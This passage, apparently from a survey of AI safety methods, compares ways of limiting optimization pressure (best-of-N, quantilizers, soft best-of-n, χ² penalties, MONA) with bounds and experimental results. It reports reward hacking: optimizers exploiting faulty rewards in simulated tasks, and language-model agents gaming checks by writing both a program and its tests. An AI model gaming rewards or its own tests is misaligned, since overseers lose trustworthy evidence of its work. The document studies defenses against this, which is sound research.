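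If the objective left out the catastrophe, no search budget would help, because the search would not count the catastrophe against the action even if it occurred in a simulation. A small budget protects only against harmful plans that are hard to find, and it makes the search just as likely to miss good plans that are equally hard to find.

### Limits that do not lapse with more compute

In best-of-N, a single number sets both the amount of computation and the degree of restraint. Huang and colleagues show what this costs. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base model's responses. Let C measure how much more often a good comparison policy gives its responses than the base model does. With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants left out, the loss compared with that policy is at most

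C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.56 at N = 100 and falls to its minimum of 0.31 near N = 440. By N = 10,000 it has risen to 1, which makes it uninformative. On some problems, the loss itself provably grows in proportion to ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

Their alternative adds a penalty with a fixed weight β for moving away from the base model, measured by the χ² divergence. It returns response y with probability

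D(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − τ)/β},

where r̂ is the reward model's score and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bound on the loss becomes ε√C + βC + ε²/β, which is 0.095 in the example with β = 0.0032. It requires a few thousand samples and holds for any larger number.

A quantilizer can also use extra computation without losing its restraint. The agent draws M actions from D, ranks them and picks one at random from the top m. Each sample has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so no action becomes more than M/m times as likely as under D. This limit is 10 whether the agent picks from the top 100 of 1,000 samples or the top 100,000 of a million.

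Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues use, picks among n samples with probability proportional to e^(b × score) for a fixed b. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no sample's chance of selection exceeds e^b/n, which again gives a fixed cap. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest factor by which an action can become more likely | Weaker with more compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | yes |
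| PUCT with fixed c | no fixed cap | yes |
| Quantilizer | 1/q | no |
| Soft best-of-n with fixed b | e^b | no |
| χ² penalty with fixed β | 1/β + 1 | no |

These factors limit harm only if the base distribution is safe. A network trained to imitate people only approximates how they act. If people would take some harmful action once in a million decisions but the network gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer could take it 10% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that such errors are likely in unfamiliar situations, because a careful Bayesian imitator is slow to rule out simple behaviour there and policies that nearly maximize reward tend to be simple. The paper proposes using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

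The limit on harm also helps little if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits and harms. Suppose half of them have a hidden benefit of 10 and half a hidden harm of 10. Under imitation, these effects average to zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half. Carey proves that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit. If only hidden harms are limited, pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee.

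Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), with 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations for each. Pure optimizers exploited the faulty reward in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

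Someone also has to choose q, b or β. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit as a matter of principle. Khalaf and colleagues estimate that point from a sample of responses with known true scores, but the sample may not include rare failures.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does not expect quantilizers and similar agents to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, harmless or not. *MONA* (2025) instead limits the kind of optimization. Its training rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. A multi-step plan therefore gets no training reward for a later payoff the overseer did not foresee. According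 to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, this can prevent multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, for example when an agent writes both a program and its tests.
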